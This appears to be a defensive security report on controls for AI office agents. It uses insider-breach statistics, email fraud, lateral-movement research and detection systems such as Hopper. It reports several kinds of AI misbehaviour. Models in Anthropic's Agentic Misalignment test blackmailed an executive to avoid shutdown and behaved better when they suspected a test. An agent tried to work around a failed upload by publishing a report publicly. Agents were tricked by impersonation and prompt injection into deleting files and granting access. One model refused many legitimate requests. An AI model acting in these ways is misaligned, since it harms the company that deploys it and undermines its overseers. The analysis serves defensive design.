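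For stolen data, the typical insider breach was larger in both editions, but outsiders took far more in total in the only edition with separate totals. Expected harm depends on the total, so on this evidence outsiders were the greater danger. This is still weak support for letting an agent's internal actions through, because Verizon looked only at breaches and who caused them. A company setting rules for an agent needs to estimate how likely a proposed action is to do harm. That also requires knowing how many similar actions were harmless, which neither edition reports.

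### What the 2026 figures count

Verizon's 2026 edition is much broader, covering more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including law enforcement agencies, insurers and other investigators. External actors were involved in 88 percent of these breaches and internal actors in 12 percent, down from 18 percent a year earlier.

That fall may come from a change in Verizon's data, so it doesn't show that employees behaved better. Verizon says it has expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware, public extortion and espionage campaigns. Adding thousands of attacks by outsiders would shrink the insider share even if the number of insider breaches stayed the same. ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR Compromised* reports that the insider share rose from 20 percent in the 2023 edition to 35 percent in the 2024 edition, and that 73 percent of the internal breaches in 2024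 were errors. Such large swings probably reflect who supplied the data more than what insiders did.

Many of the internal breaches in the 2026 edition were mistakes too. Verizon lists 1,750 breaches under "Miscellaneous Errors" and 766 under "Privilege Misuse", its category for people who abuse access they legitimately hold. Even the misuse was often fairly innocent. The motive was convenience in 60 percent of the misuse breaches and money in 33 percent. Verizon's example of convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home.

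Among the most common errors were misdelivery, or sending data to the wrong recipient, and misconfiguration, such as putting a database on the internet without proper access controls. In cases like these, the actor is an insider but the data usually ends up outside, so a control on outgoing data might have stopped some of them. They are better evidence for restricting what leaves an organization than the 88 percent figure, which describes who caused a breach but not where the data went.

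Verizon also defines a breach as the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorized party. If an insider corrupts records or shuts down a system, Verizon counts that separately, as an "incident". The 12 percent would therefore exclude many of the worst things an agent could do internally.

### The actor and the access

Verizon codes its cases with VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. According to VERIS's *Threat Actions*, misuse and hacking can follow similar routes and have similar results, but in misuse someone had granted the actor access, while in hacking the actor obtained it illegitimately. An outsider who logs in with an employee's stolen password is therefore an external actor who has committed hacking, even though the activity appears on every system under a valid employee account.

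This affects many cases. In one of Verizon's categories, basic attacks on web applications, stolen credentials are the most common technique and 100 percent of the actors are listed as external. Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39 percent of all breaches other than errors and misuse, or roughly 7,800 breaches. Adding the 2,516 cases of error and misuse gives about 10,300, or 45 percent of the total. This is only a crude estimate of how often legitimate access played a part, since credential abuse may include customers' accounts as well as employees'. Even so, it suggests the 12 percent figure greatly understates how often harm comes through access that an organization would recognize as its own.

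MITRE's *Valid Accounts*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists many outside groups that use legitimate accounts to carry out attacks. In one campaign, run largely by AI, the attacker used harvested credentials to log in to victims' internal interfaces and databases. The attacker was an outsider, but a control that trusted requests from valid internal accounts would have had no basis for blocking the logins.

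Hijacked agents create the same difficulty. When a criminal's email tricks the wholesaler's agent into changing a supplier's bank details (e), Verizon's approach classes the actor as external, but a control that checks only the account and the destination would class the action as internal. If the criminal also obtained data, the case could count toward the 88 percent and appear to show that danger comes from outside, even though a rule allowing internal actions had let the attack through.

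The scheme can also leave out the company's own part in the loss. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) doesn't count an employee as an actor in a breach if their only role was an unintentional error that left a system open to someone else's attack. By the same logic, an administrator who accidentally gave the agent more access to payment records than it needed wouldn't be counted as an internal actor, even though narrower access might have prevented the fraud.

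More basically, statistics that compare one kind of actor with another can't be used to decide which of the wholesaler's eight actions need approval, because the same agent would perform all of them, from posting the lunch menu (c) to deleting the production database (f).

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, classifies stolen credentials the way IBM does. In its 2026 survey on the cost of insider risks, organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider risk, sponsored the survey. Ponemon questioned security and IT staff at organizations that had already had a serious insider incident, so the figure is self-reported and may not represent other organizations. It also offers no comparison with outside attacks that don't involve an insider's account. The average is some evidence that misuse of legitimate access can go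 on for a long time, but it doesn't show that such misuse does more damage than an attack from outside.

### What carries over from employees to agents

The importance of access is the finding that applies most clearly to AI agents. IT administrators make up a small part of most workforces, yet they were responsible for half of the insider breaches in Verizon's 2008 report. Ordinary employees caused another 41 percent, so a breach didn't require broad privileges. But broad privileges increase the damage a person can do, and an administrator's credentials do the same for an agent.

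Insiders are also hard to catch because, as Verizon notes, they often use access that their employer granted them for their work. Likewise, an agent that reads the payment records every morning attracts no attention when it reads them for an attacker. Agents can also do much more than a person could before anyone notices. At one action every ten seconds, an agent would perform almost 580,000 actions in 67 days. A company can cut off an agent's credentials in moments, so the time it takes to notice the problem matters more than the time it takes to stop the agent.

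Companies that supply Verizon with insider data find that a small group of people commits a disproportionate share of policy violations, so a security team can reduce the risk by watching that group. This may work less well with agents, because if a company runs 200 copies of the same model, a prompt injection that fools one copy may well fool the others. The copies would still differ in what they can access and whose text they read, and those differences are probably a better guide to which ones need watching.

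Motives carry over less neatly from employees to agents. An agent has no debts and isn't planning to start a rival business, so much of the research on greed and grievance may be irrelevant. Convenience is an exception. It is the most common motive for misuse in Verizon's data and the one with the closest parallel in agents. An employee who mails files home to keep working resembles the agent at Anthropic that tried to publish a report on a public site after an internal upload failed. Both are trying to finish a task and treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around.

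Employers also rely on the threat of dismissal or prosecution. A company can switch an agent off to stop the harm, but there's little reason to think the prospect of shutdown deters an agent the way dismissal deters a person. Training an agent to fear shutdown would be a strange solution, because it would give the agent a reason to resist its operators.

Deterrence has limits with people too. Verizon describes North Korean IT workers who used stolen identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, often several at once. It estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that there are a few thousand of them. Some were among their employers' best new recruits. A person working under someone else's name, in a country whose government won't extradite them, has much less to fear from dismissal or prosecution than an ordinary employee.

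A company that lets its staff act freely inside its systems relies partly on its knowledge of them and partly on their fear of being caught. It loses much of that protection when it gives an agent the same access. It can record every tool call and restrict the agent far more tightly than most employees would tolerate, but these advantages come from monitoring and limits, so they don't support a rule that allows internal actions without either.

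### Can an agent be a malicious insider?

The best-known test of whether an agent would act against its own organization is now mostly of historical interest. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where the models could read and send email without approval. The researchers gave each model a harmless business goal, then threatened to replace the model, put its goal in conflict with the company's new direction, or did both.

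In the main scenario, company emails available to the model showed that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In another scenario, models could leak confidential plans to a rival company whose aims matched their own, and some did.

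A boundary-based rule that held mail leaving the company for approval would have given a person the chance to stop the leak. It would have let the blackmail message through, because the company's agent sent that message to one of the company's executives.

The main objection is that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers showed the model the affair and the shutdown plan together and ruled out most ordinary responses, so blackmail was an obvious next step in the story. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. A company therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often its own agent would do anything similar.

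Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This counts against a stronger version of the objection, that the models recognized the fiction and played along, because a model acting out a story should have blackmailed more often when it said it was being tested. But what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and the researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random.

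Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had avoided blackmail entirely in this evaluation. That is good evidence that developers can train this behaviour away. It is weaker evidence about situations that nobody has tested, especially since the comparison in Claude Opus 4 suggests that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. For a company using agents now, blackmail looks like a much less pressing concern than an agent that exceeds its instructions or follows an attacker's. Either kind of agent can do its damage using only the access that the company granted.

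## What does fraud from colleagues' accounts show about trusting internal messages?

An attacker who takes over an employee's account gains the employee's access and the trust of people who know them. For years, criminals have used this trust to steal money, so their methods are a good test of any rule that treats internal messages as safe.

### How business email compromise works

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a criminal uses a hijacked or imitated business email account to obtain money or data. A typical payment fraud has five steps:

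1. The criminal finds out who pays a company's bills and whose requests that person normally follows.
2. The criminal hijacks or imitates the email account of someone the payer trusts, such as a manager, a supplier or a lawyer.
3. Writing as that person, the criminal asks for a payment or announces that a supplier has changed banks.
4. The payer sends the money to an account the criminal controls.
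5. The criminal moves it on, often abroad, before anyone notices.

A boundary-based control that treats outside mail with suspicion helps if the criminal imitates a colleague in the second step, but it gives no warning if the criminal hijacks the colleague's account. An imitator writes from an outside address that resembles the real one or displays a familiar name, and software can catch this by comparing the full address with the company's directory. A hijacker signs in as the employee, and the message passes every check on its origin because it did come from that account.

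Victims reported losing about $3.05 billion to business email compromise (BEC) in 2025, more than to any other type of crime except investment fraud, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That is about $123,000 for each of the 24,768 complaints. Most of the money was sent by bank transfer.

The $3 billion total doesn't show how much of this fraud came from inside the victim's own organization. The FBI's definition doesn't separate hijacked accounts from imitated ones, and it covers phone numbers and virtual meetings as well as email. In two of the cases the FBI describes, home buyers received payment instructions that seemed to come from outsiders they expected to hear from, their title company or their lawyers. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that the total also leaves out unreported fraud. The total is therefore good evidence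 that believable fraudulent payment requests cause large losses, but a company can't use it to decide how far to trust its own staff's accounts.

### Lateral phishing at 92 organizations

In lateral phishing, an attacker uses an employee's hijacked account to send phishing emails to colleagues or outside contacts. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) looked for it in 113 million emails that employees of 92 organizations, all customers of the security company Barracuda Networks, sent between April and October 2018. They found 1,902 phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 of the organizations.

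The researchers chose 23 of the 92 organizations because someone there had already reported an attack, so the overall figure of 33 out of 92 overstates how common the problem was. The other 69 were a random sample, and 10 of them, or just over 14 percent, had at least one incident during the seven months. With a sample that small, the true share among Barracuda's customers could plausibly be from 8 to 25 percent.

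The attackers wrote to 101,276 people, of whom 41,740 belonged to the same organization as the hijacked account. A rule that held mail to outsiders for approval would have protected most of the recipients, but not the 41 percent inside the organization.

Ho and colleagues couldn't see directly whether an attack worked, so they counted a success when a recipient's account began sending similar phishing soon afterwards, usually within two days. By this measure, 17 of the 154 attackers, or 11 percent, took over at least 23 more accounts between them. The true figure is probably higher, since the method misses victims at other organizations and any account the attacker used for something other than phishing.

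The median rate was one new account taken over for every 542 colleagues targeted, and the most efficient attacker needed only 26. Most attackers took over no accounts that the researchers could detect, so the median must describe only the successful ones. Employees were evidently rarely fooled, even when the message came from a colleague's real address, but an attacker who can write to the whole company needs only one employee to make a mistake.

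Most of these attackers used little of what they could have learned from the mailbox. They tailored the content to the recipient or organization in only 13 of the 180 incidents, about 7 percent, and addressed recipients by name in just three. The messages usually announced a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. Some attackers put in more work. One replied to recipients who asked whether the email was genuine, and deleted the evidence from the mailbox.

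The study provides much less evidence about payment fraud, because its detector looked for malicious links. The researchers knew of only 12 hijacked accounts that had sent a fake payment request or a malicious attachment, and only because users had reported them. They would probably have missed a single, careful request to one person in accounting.

### Has AI made tailoring cheap?

Writing a personal message to each of several hundred contacts would have taken an attacker days in 2018, but a language model can now do most of that work. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails that drew on the target's public social media with real targeted phishing emails from an industry collection. AI judges rated 75 to 92 percent of the AI-written emails as personalized, depending on the model, but only 8.6 percent of the real ones. The paper attributes the difference mainly to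 the social media material and only partly to fluent writing. A hijacked mailbox would presumably be an even better source, since it shows what the victim is working on and with whom.

Those ratings don't measure how people responded to the emails. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of earlier research, cites a 2024 study that did, and it found that AI-written lateral phishing worked as well as messages by communications professionals. Emails that used internal information were particularly good at getting employees to respond. This suggests that the 7 percent figure for tailored content is the most outdated number in Ho and colleagues' study.

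It's less clear that easier tailoring has increased losses. Only 135 of the BEC complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, and they accounted for about $30 million, or 1 percent of total BEC losses. This must be an undercount, because victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote an email. But total BEC losses were only 10 percent higher than in 2024 and 3 percent higher than in 2023, so AI had not caused a very large increase in reported losses by the end of 2025. Email defences have also changed since 2018, so a company shouldn't use the 14 percent or the one in 542 as current rates, which could be higher or lower.

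### From an internal message to an outside bank account

Suppose a criminal has the email password of the wholesaler's purchasing manager. The criminal reads the manager's mail and learns that the company is about to pay a large invoice. The criminal then writes to the office agent from the manager's account, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and asking the agent to update the payment record before Friday.

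| Step | What crosses the organizational boundary | Check that might stop the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal signs in as the manager | A login with a valid password | Unusual location or device |
| The "manager" writes to the agent | Nothing | None that looks only at sender and recipient |
| The agent changes the bank details (e) | Nothing | Confirming the new account with the supplier |
| The company pays the invoice | Money | Holding the first payment to a new account |
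| The criminal moves the money on | Nothing more | A recall by the bank, if it acts in time |

The criminal may have plenty of time to prepare. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) covers 159 hijacked accounts at 111 organizations. In more than a third of them, the attacker was active over a week or more. In 78 percent, the attacker opened only email applications, which is all this fraud requires. Checks on logins help but aren't reliable. The researchers looked closely at ten accounts where their location and device rules had found nothing. In six of those, the attacker had signed in only from places near the real user.

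A control that checks the message's recipient fails here because the message stays inside the company and only the money leaves. A list of approved suppliers would also fail, because the supplier is genuine and the company has paid it for years. Only the account number is unfamiliar, so the useful check is to compare it with the accounts the company has paid before. The best time to do this is when someone changes the record, because by Friday the false number will be part of the supplier's ordinary entry and the payment will look routine.

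A payment's destination account can help reveal fraud. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had asked for a freeze on the same account a month earlier, after a house buyer in Missouri sent $1.3 million to it. Because of that history, the receiving bank asked the city's bank to confirm the payment instructions. They turned out to be false, and the city's bank recalled the money. Nobody could have found the account's history by examining the email.

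Victims can't count on this sort of luck. The FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 fraud cases in 2025, including many that weren't BEC, and froze 58 percent of the money involved. A payment to a criminal is often easier to reverse than the disclosure of a secret, but only if someone notices quickly.

The usual way to confirm a new bank account is to contact the other party through a second channel, one that the suspicious message didn't supply. A clerk might phone the supplier on a number already on file, so that a criminal would need to control both the manager's mailbox and the supplier's phone line. Replying to the email isn't enough, because the criminal may answer, as one attacker did in a study by Ho and colleagues. An incoming call is also weak evidence, since the FBI warns that criminals clone voices to request transfers.

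The clerk needs to call the supplier rather than the manager, because only the supplier knows whether it has changed banks. The manager could honestly confirm that he sent the request and still be wrong, if an email from the supplier's hijacked account had fooled him.

### Agents as readers of internal messages

Agents don't seem to make such checks reliably on their own. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) put agents in simulated apps where an AI attacker posed as someone the user trusted and tried to obtain money or credentials. In workplace scenarios, the attacks succeeded 31.7 percent of the time in Chinese and 65.0 percent in English. Across the Chinese tasks, the 11 standard models verified only about 14.5 percent of the claims they could have checked. Attacks succeeded far more often when the researchers removed the agents' means of checking. In the hardest tasks, accomplices confirmed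 the false story when the agent asked about it, and some agents then went ahead with more confidence.

The impersonators in this test wrote through outside channels, so the results show how agents respond to someone who appears to be an acquaintance. A message that the company's own system marks as internal could well be more convincing.

More recent models did better in a related test, although the tasks were different. In *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), attackers with forged documents, images and websites succeeded between 7.1 and 34.5 percent of the time, depending on which of seven models they targeted. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate, but it also wrongly refused 32.1 percent of legitimate requests, which would make it impractical as an office agent. This is a reason to build the check on new bank accounts into the payment system, where it applies to a few important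 actions, rather than rely on the agent to suspect everyone.

An agent can do harm even when the real user's instruction is harmless. "Update the supplier's details from the latest email" is a normal request, but the email may be fraudulent. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks in which the user's instruction was innocent but the surrounding material or the result was harmful. Given three attempts at each task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, now an old model, did something harmful at least once in 73 percent of them. Models refused much more often when the researchers rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious.

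Agents can also be wrong about who sent a message. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester on the chat service Discord changed his display name to the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had been talking, the agent checked the account's permanent ID and noticed the deception. When the tester opened a new private channel under the same false name, the agent took him for the owner and complied with his requests to delete files and hand over administrative access.

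Some attacks forge the sender's details only in the text the agent reads. A mail tool typically gives the model a block of text with the sender's name, the subject and the body. An outsider can write an email whose body contains what looks like a second email with a false sender. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to email, attributed such a message to the false sender. A similar trick worked on Claude Code when it read Slack. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes a more extreme version, in which the model mistakes part of an email for an instruction from its user.

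A company can have ordinary software verify the sender's permanent ID and decide what the sender may request, so the model doesn't have to infer either from text. That would stop attackers who use false names or forge the sender, but not those who hijack an account, because the account's ID is genuine.

It also wouldn't help when an honest colleague passes on something dangerous, as happened at Anthropic after its exercise with the credential-stealing prompt. Staff posted the working prompt in the company's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack, so Anthropic added a canary string to the thread, distinctive text that would show up if an agent picked up the message. Anthropic doesn't report that any agent did, so this was a near miss at most.

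Still, that post was internal in every way except its potential effect. Employees wrote it for good reasons, in a channel for employees, and it contained instructions that they knew would work. The post also casts some doubt on the "near zero" risk that Anthropic's security team assigned to an agent that read only internal logs and Slack messages, because people often paste customer emails and website text into Slack. Anthropic warns of a similar mistake, where an agent trusts another agent's output because it came from "us".

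*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) distinguishes between authenticating the sender, verifying the claim and authorizing the action. In the wholesaler's case, a valid login from the manager's account is no evidence that the supplier has changed banks, and it doesn't establish whether the manager may approve the change alone. An agent should therefore treat internal messages as untrusted input when they lead to a payment, a change of access or the release of a secret, even if it accepts them for everything else.

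### Agents as senders

An agent that is allowed to write to colleagues without approval can become a source of lateral phishing. If a prompt injection hijacks the wholesaler's agent, the agent can read the company's mail, write a different message to each person and answer their questions. Most of the attackers in 2018 didn't bother to do these things. If the agent sends mail under an employee's name, recipients have no obvious way to tell that a machine wrote it.

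Ho and colleagues' detector suggests a better control than checking the address alone. Its two most informative signals were how rare the linked website was and how many people received the email. Of the accounts behind attacks that users reported in the first three months, 95 percent had written to at least 25 people. The wholesaler could let its agent send ordinary internal messages freely but hold any that link to an unfamiliar site, and limit the agent to 25 recipients a day unless someone approves more. At one success per 542 recipients, an attacker who stayed within the limit could expect to compromise one new account in about three weeks. Better-tailored emails would work faster, so the limit mainly gives someone time to notice the attack.

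The lunch menu (c) would need an exception because it goes to everyone. A company could let the agent post plain text without links in one general channel.

### When lighter checks make sense

Internal senders are almost certainly still safer on average. In Ho and colleagues' data, about one in 59,000 emails sent by employees, including mail to outsiders, was a known phishing message. Any undetected attacks would make the real rate higher, but the deliberate choice of 23 affected organizations inflates the figure. The researchers didn't measure incoming mail from strangers, but it's hard to believe that so few of those messages are malicious.

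With a rate this low, checking everything would be a mistake. Ho and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged fewer than four emails in a million, yet only 23 percent of its alerts in the main test were real attacks. A detector with auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent would flag about 4,000 harmless emails in every million to find at most 17 bad ones, and staff would soon ignore it.

But the average fraud rate for internal mail understates the risk of a request to change bank details. Most internal messages are about routine matters such as meetings and orders, while a criminal with a stolen mailbox wants money or more access. Fraud is therefore concentrated in the few messages that request these things, and those are the ones to check.

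Suppose a phone call costs $2.50 in employee time and always exposes a fraud, and that a fraud costs $123,000, the average loss per BEC complaint. The call is worth making if more than about one request in 49,000 is fraudulent. Fraud is rarer than that in internal email as a whole, even if every phishing message is assumed to cost the company $123,000, which is far too high. If the wholesaler handles 200 changes of bank details a year, calling to check each one is worthwhile as long as it expects at least one fraud every 250 years or so.

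Lighter checks on internal messages are reasonable when the worst likely result is small or easy to undo. The agent can move a meeting based on a message from a colleague's account, because if the request was false, somebody will complain and move it back. But the company should phone to confirm any request to pay into a new bank account, whether it came from a colleague or a stranger.

The base rate is also low partly because most employees who received a phishing email from a colleague's account apparently didn't fall for it, which limited what the attacker could gain. If companies deploy agents that carry out any internal request, a stolen mailbox will be worth more to criminals, and a rate measured on human recipients will be a poor guide to how often criminals try to use one.

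## What does lateral movement show about chains of permitted internal steps?

The fraud against the wholesaler needed only one hijacked mailbox, because the purchasing manager already had the authority the criminal wanted. An attacker who wants the production database but has only a warehouse clerk's laptop must reach it by lateral movement, using each machine or account to get into the next. The company's own rules may permit every one of these logins. Lateral movement is therefore a hard test for any control that judges an agent's actions one at a time and allows the internal ones.

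### Access rights as a graph

Security researchers represent these routes as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. In *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), the points are machines, accounts and groups of accounts, and an arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can also control B.

Suppose Alice is logged in to her desktop. One arrow runs from the desktop to her account, and another from her account to a laptop she administers. She also belongs to a project group whose members administer a test machine, so arrows run from her account to the group and from the group to that machine. An attacker who takes over the desktop can follow the arrows to the laptop and the test machine. Removing Alice from the project group deletes the arrow from her account to the group, so the attacker can no longer reach the test machine.

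The arrow from the desktop to Alice's account is the easiest to overlook. When she logs in, the desktop receives a ticket that lets it make requests in her name, so that she doesn't have to keep typing her password. Anyone who controls the desktop can use the ticket too. The attacker can then enter every machine Alice administers, collect the tickets of whoever is logged in there, and repeat the process. Dunagan and colleagues call this an "identity snowball". The login system works as designed throughout, because it is meant to trust a machine to act for its user.

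A routine review of permissions can miss such chains. SpecterOps, which sells software for finding them, distinguishes access graphs from attack graphs in *State of Attack Path Management* (2025). An access graph records what each account may use, while an attack graph records which other accounts and machines someone could take over from that account. SpecterOps found that at some companies every ordinary user was an administrator on every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody had noticed because the users never used the privilege. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, quotes John Lambert of Microsoft: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." A rule that sorts an agent's actions into internal and external is a list in this sense.

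### How far one machine can reach

Dunagan and colleagues built their graph for one large organization from eight and a half days of logins in March 2007. The graph had almost 198,000 machines, 92,000 accounts and 4.5 million arrows. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to, and traced the paths leading out of each. From 981 of them, an attacker could have taken over more than 1,000 other machines.

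They blame an accumulation of "locally reasonable decisions". For example, an administrator gives a large group access to a demonstration machine because nobody has chosen the presenter yet, then forgets to withdraw the access. The grant makes sense to the person who makes it, and nobody checks whether it completes a path that an attacker could follow.

Their software looked for changes that would break up the most paths across the whole graph, and the researchers accepted only those that would let people keep doing their jobs. The first round of changes cut the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453, and after ten rounds it was 41. Simpler rules, which judged each account or group by its own logins and privileges, did much worse. Confining the accounts that looked riskiest to one machine each left 776 dangerous starting machines, and removing administrator rights from the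 riskiest groups left 503. Doing both left 240. These figures are calculations on a single organization's graph, but they are good evidence that looking at permissions one by one is a poor way to find the ones that matter.

In *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, Powell (2019) modelled an attacker as an infection spreading through a real Windows network of about 3,500 machines. When Powell counted only the administrator accounts stored on each machine, one infected machine could reach 2.9 others on average. Adding the accounts of administrators who had recently logged in raised the average to 373.

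That average probably describes few actual machines. Only about a tenth of them held a usable login of this kind, and only 35 of roughly 2,000 local administrator accounts could reach one. Most machines must still have led almost nowhere, while a few led almost everywhere. In the organization that Dunagan and colleagues studied, by contrast, nearly every machine was a good starting point. Powell warns against generalizing from the numbers, and the difference between the two networks supports that warning, so a company has to measure its own graph.

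Two of Powell's workstations show why a count of direct permissions can mislead. The first could log in directly to 73 machines and reach 80 in at most two steps. The second could log in directly to only 26, but it could also reach 80, in up to five steps. Powell then modelled a ban on remote logins by local accounts, which breaks many long chains. Under the ban, the first workstation could still reach 67 machines, but the second could reach only three.

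Both studies assume that the attacker succeeds at every step, so they give an upper limit on how far an attacker could get rather than a forecast. Long chains still appear to be common. Ngo cites a 2025 report in which about 70 percent of users in the networks examined had at least one path to the most critical accounts and systems.

### A small example with an agent

Suppose the wholesaler adds an agent to keep its stock figures up to date. The stock agent is permitted only to edit the stock spreadsheet and to send requests to the agent that releases code to the company's website.

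| Steps | Newly within reach | What makes the step possible | Total in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock spreadsheet; release agent | The stock agent's own permissions | 2 |
| 2 | Purchase orders; website code | An ordering program reads the spreadsheet every night; the release agent can change the website | 4 |
| 3 | Payments to suppliers; production database; customers' browsers | The company pays for what it orders; the website has a database password and runs in customers' browsers | 7 |

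A boundary-based control would allow both of the stock agent's permissions, because editing a spreadsheet and messaging another company agent are internal actions. But one of the chains ends in customers' browsers, outside the company. If the control checks only what the stock agent does, it won't detect that chain crossing the boundary.

Arrows between agents are less certain than arrows between Windows machines, because the release agent might refuse a strange request, whereas an administrator's ticket works every time. Suppose an attacker has hijacked the stock agent, and each step beyond its own permissions succeeds one time in five. The attacker then has a 20 percent chance of changing the website's code and a 4 percent chance of getting through it to the production database. If losing the database would cost $1 million, that path adds $40,000 to the expected harm. Ruining the spreadsheet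 is certain to succeed but adds only $500 if that is what repairing it costs, so most of the risk lies two steps beyond the agent's own permissions.

This also shows where to put a check. If a person reliably reviews every release, the stock agent can no longer reach the website code, the database or the customers' browsers. It can still reach four things, and it loses nothing it needs for its job.

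Another way to delete arrows is to keep credentials away from the agent. Clinton says that at Anthropic, the environment an agent runs in should never hold a credential worth stealing. In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, the company's office agent, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credential to each request. Dunagan and colleagues similarly wanted powerful administrators to log in only to a few secure machines, so that their tickets wouldn't be left on other machines. The proxy prevents the theft of a credential but not its misuse, since a hijacked agent can still send requests through it.

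### Detecting a path instead of a step

Organizations won't remove every path, so they also need to notice when someone is following one. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) looked for lateral movement in 784 million logins made between internal machines at Dropbox over 15 months.

In one example, an attacker takes over Alice's laptop and uses her account to log in to a server. The attacker finds Bob's credentials on that server and uses them to log in to a more sensitive machine. That machine's log shows an ordinary login by Bob, with nothing in the entry connecting it to Alice's laptop.

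Hopper, the detection system that the researchers built, reconnects the two. For each login, it searches the previous 24 hours for earlier logins that could have led to it, and works back to the person whose machine started the chain. It then looks for two signs of attack:

- **A switch of credentials.** Somewhere along the path, the user name changes to one that doesn't belong to the person who started it.
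- **New access.** The path arrives at a machine that this person couldn't have entered with their own account. Hopper's stand-in for this is a machine the person hasn't used in the past month or so.

Sometimes the logs are ambiguous. If Bob had been working on the server that day, he might have made the last login himself. In such cases, Hopper scores how unusual the whole path is and raises an alert only for the most unusual paths.

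Hopper detected 309 of 327 attacks, or 94.5 percent, and averaged just under nine false alarms a day. The best earlier system, which looked for unusual individual logins, produced almost eight times as many false alarms to catch the same number of attacks. Hopper caught one simulated attack because the credentials changed along the way, even though every login followed a route that employees had used before. The earlier system would have had to raise more than 14,000 alerts over 13 months to find that attack.

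The 94.5 percent detection rate calls for some caution because the researchers simulated 326 of the 327 attacks. The other was an exercise by Dropbox's own security testers. Many of the simulated attackers kept going until they reached something the original victim couldn't access, which is one of the signs Hopper uses to detect an attack. The rate therefore applies to attackers who behave as the researchers expected. The comparison with the earlier system is still fair, since both were tested on the same attacks, and it supports judging the whole path rather than each step.

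### Where agents strain Hopper's assumptions

To keep the number of alerts manageable, Hopper ignores automated connections that a security team has approved. It gives the team a list of connections that occur at least hourly on average, appear on at least half of all days, and use an account that doesn't belong to an employee. At Dropbox, about 30 approved connections accounted for more than 16 million logins. Ignoring them was sensible because their accounts did routine jobs, such as copying files between servers, through a small set of permitted commands.

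An agent that logs in to the payment system every hour under its own account would meet all three conditions. It might look just like the file-copying jobs to a reviewer, although it could do far more with its access. If the security team approved the connection, Hopper would no longer check it. Hopper would probably still detect the agent logging in to an unfamiliar machine, but a hijacked agent may not need to do that, because its usual connections already lead to the payment records. The remedy is to base approval of an automated account on what it can do rather than on how regular its logins are.

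Hopper also assumes that a human attacker makes each move by hand and that each move produces a login. The paper acknowledges that malicious software could evade the system by waiting on a shared server for more than 24 hours, because Hopper would then no longer connect the earlier logins to the later ones. Agents could break the chain in the same way without trying to hide. If the stock agent files a request on Friday and the release agent handles it on Monday, a 24-hour search won't link the two actions.

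Agents can also extend their reach without logging in to anything. The stock agent can send a message that leads the release agent to change the website using its own account. Hopper reads login records, so the release agent would appear to be doing its usual work. A detector that could read the messages would have a different problem, because credentials normally change when agents pass work on, as when an employee asks the office agent for something and it hands the job to another agent.

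New access is therefore the more useful sign, meaning that a chain of requests has obtained something that the person or agent who started it wasn't entitled to. A company can check for this only if every request carries a reliable record of who started the chain, and ordinary logs often lack one.

### The confused deputy

The confused deputy is an old example of what happens without that record. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the "nearly true" story behind the term. Tymshare, which rented out computer time, had a compiler (a program that turns written code into something a machine can run). The compiler kept usage statistics, so the company let it write to files in its own directory. Users could also name a file in which the compiler would put debugging notes. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler was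 allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

The user had no permission to access that file, and the compiler had no reason to. Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. It should have used the company's permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the notes. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would have had to hand over a capability for the billing file, which the user didn't have.

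*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee without access to personnel records who asks an office agent for everyone's salary. The agent can read the personnel database for its administrative work, so the database returns the salaries. The employee gains new access, Hopper's second sign, through a single request. The agent should have acted with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

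Agents make this harder to enforce than it was at Tymshare. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives three reasons: prompt injection, model decisions that can vary from one attempt to the next, and authority spread over several people, agents and services.

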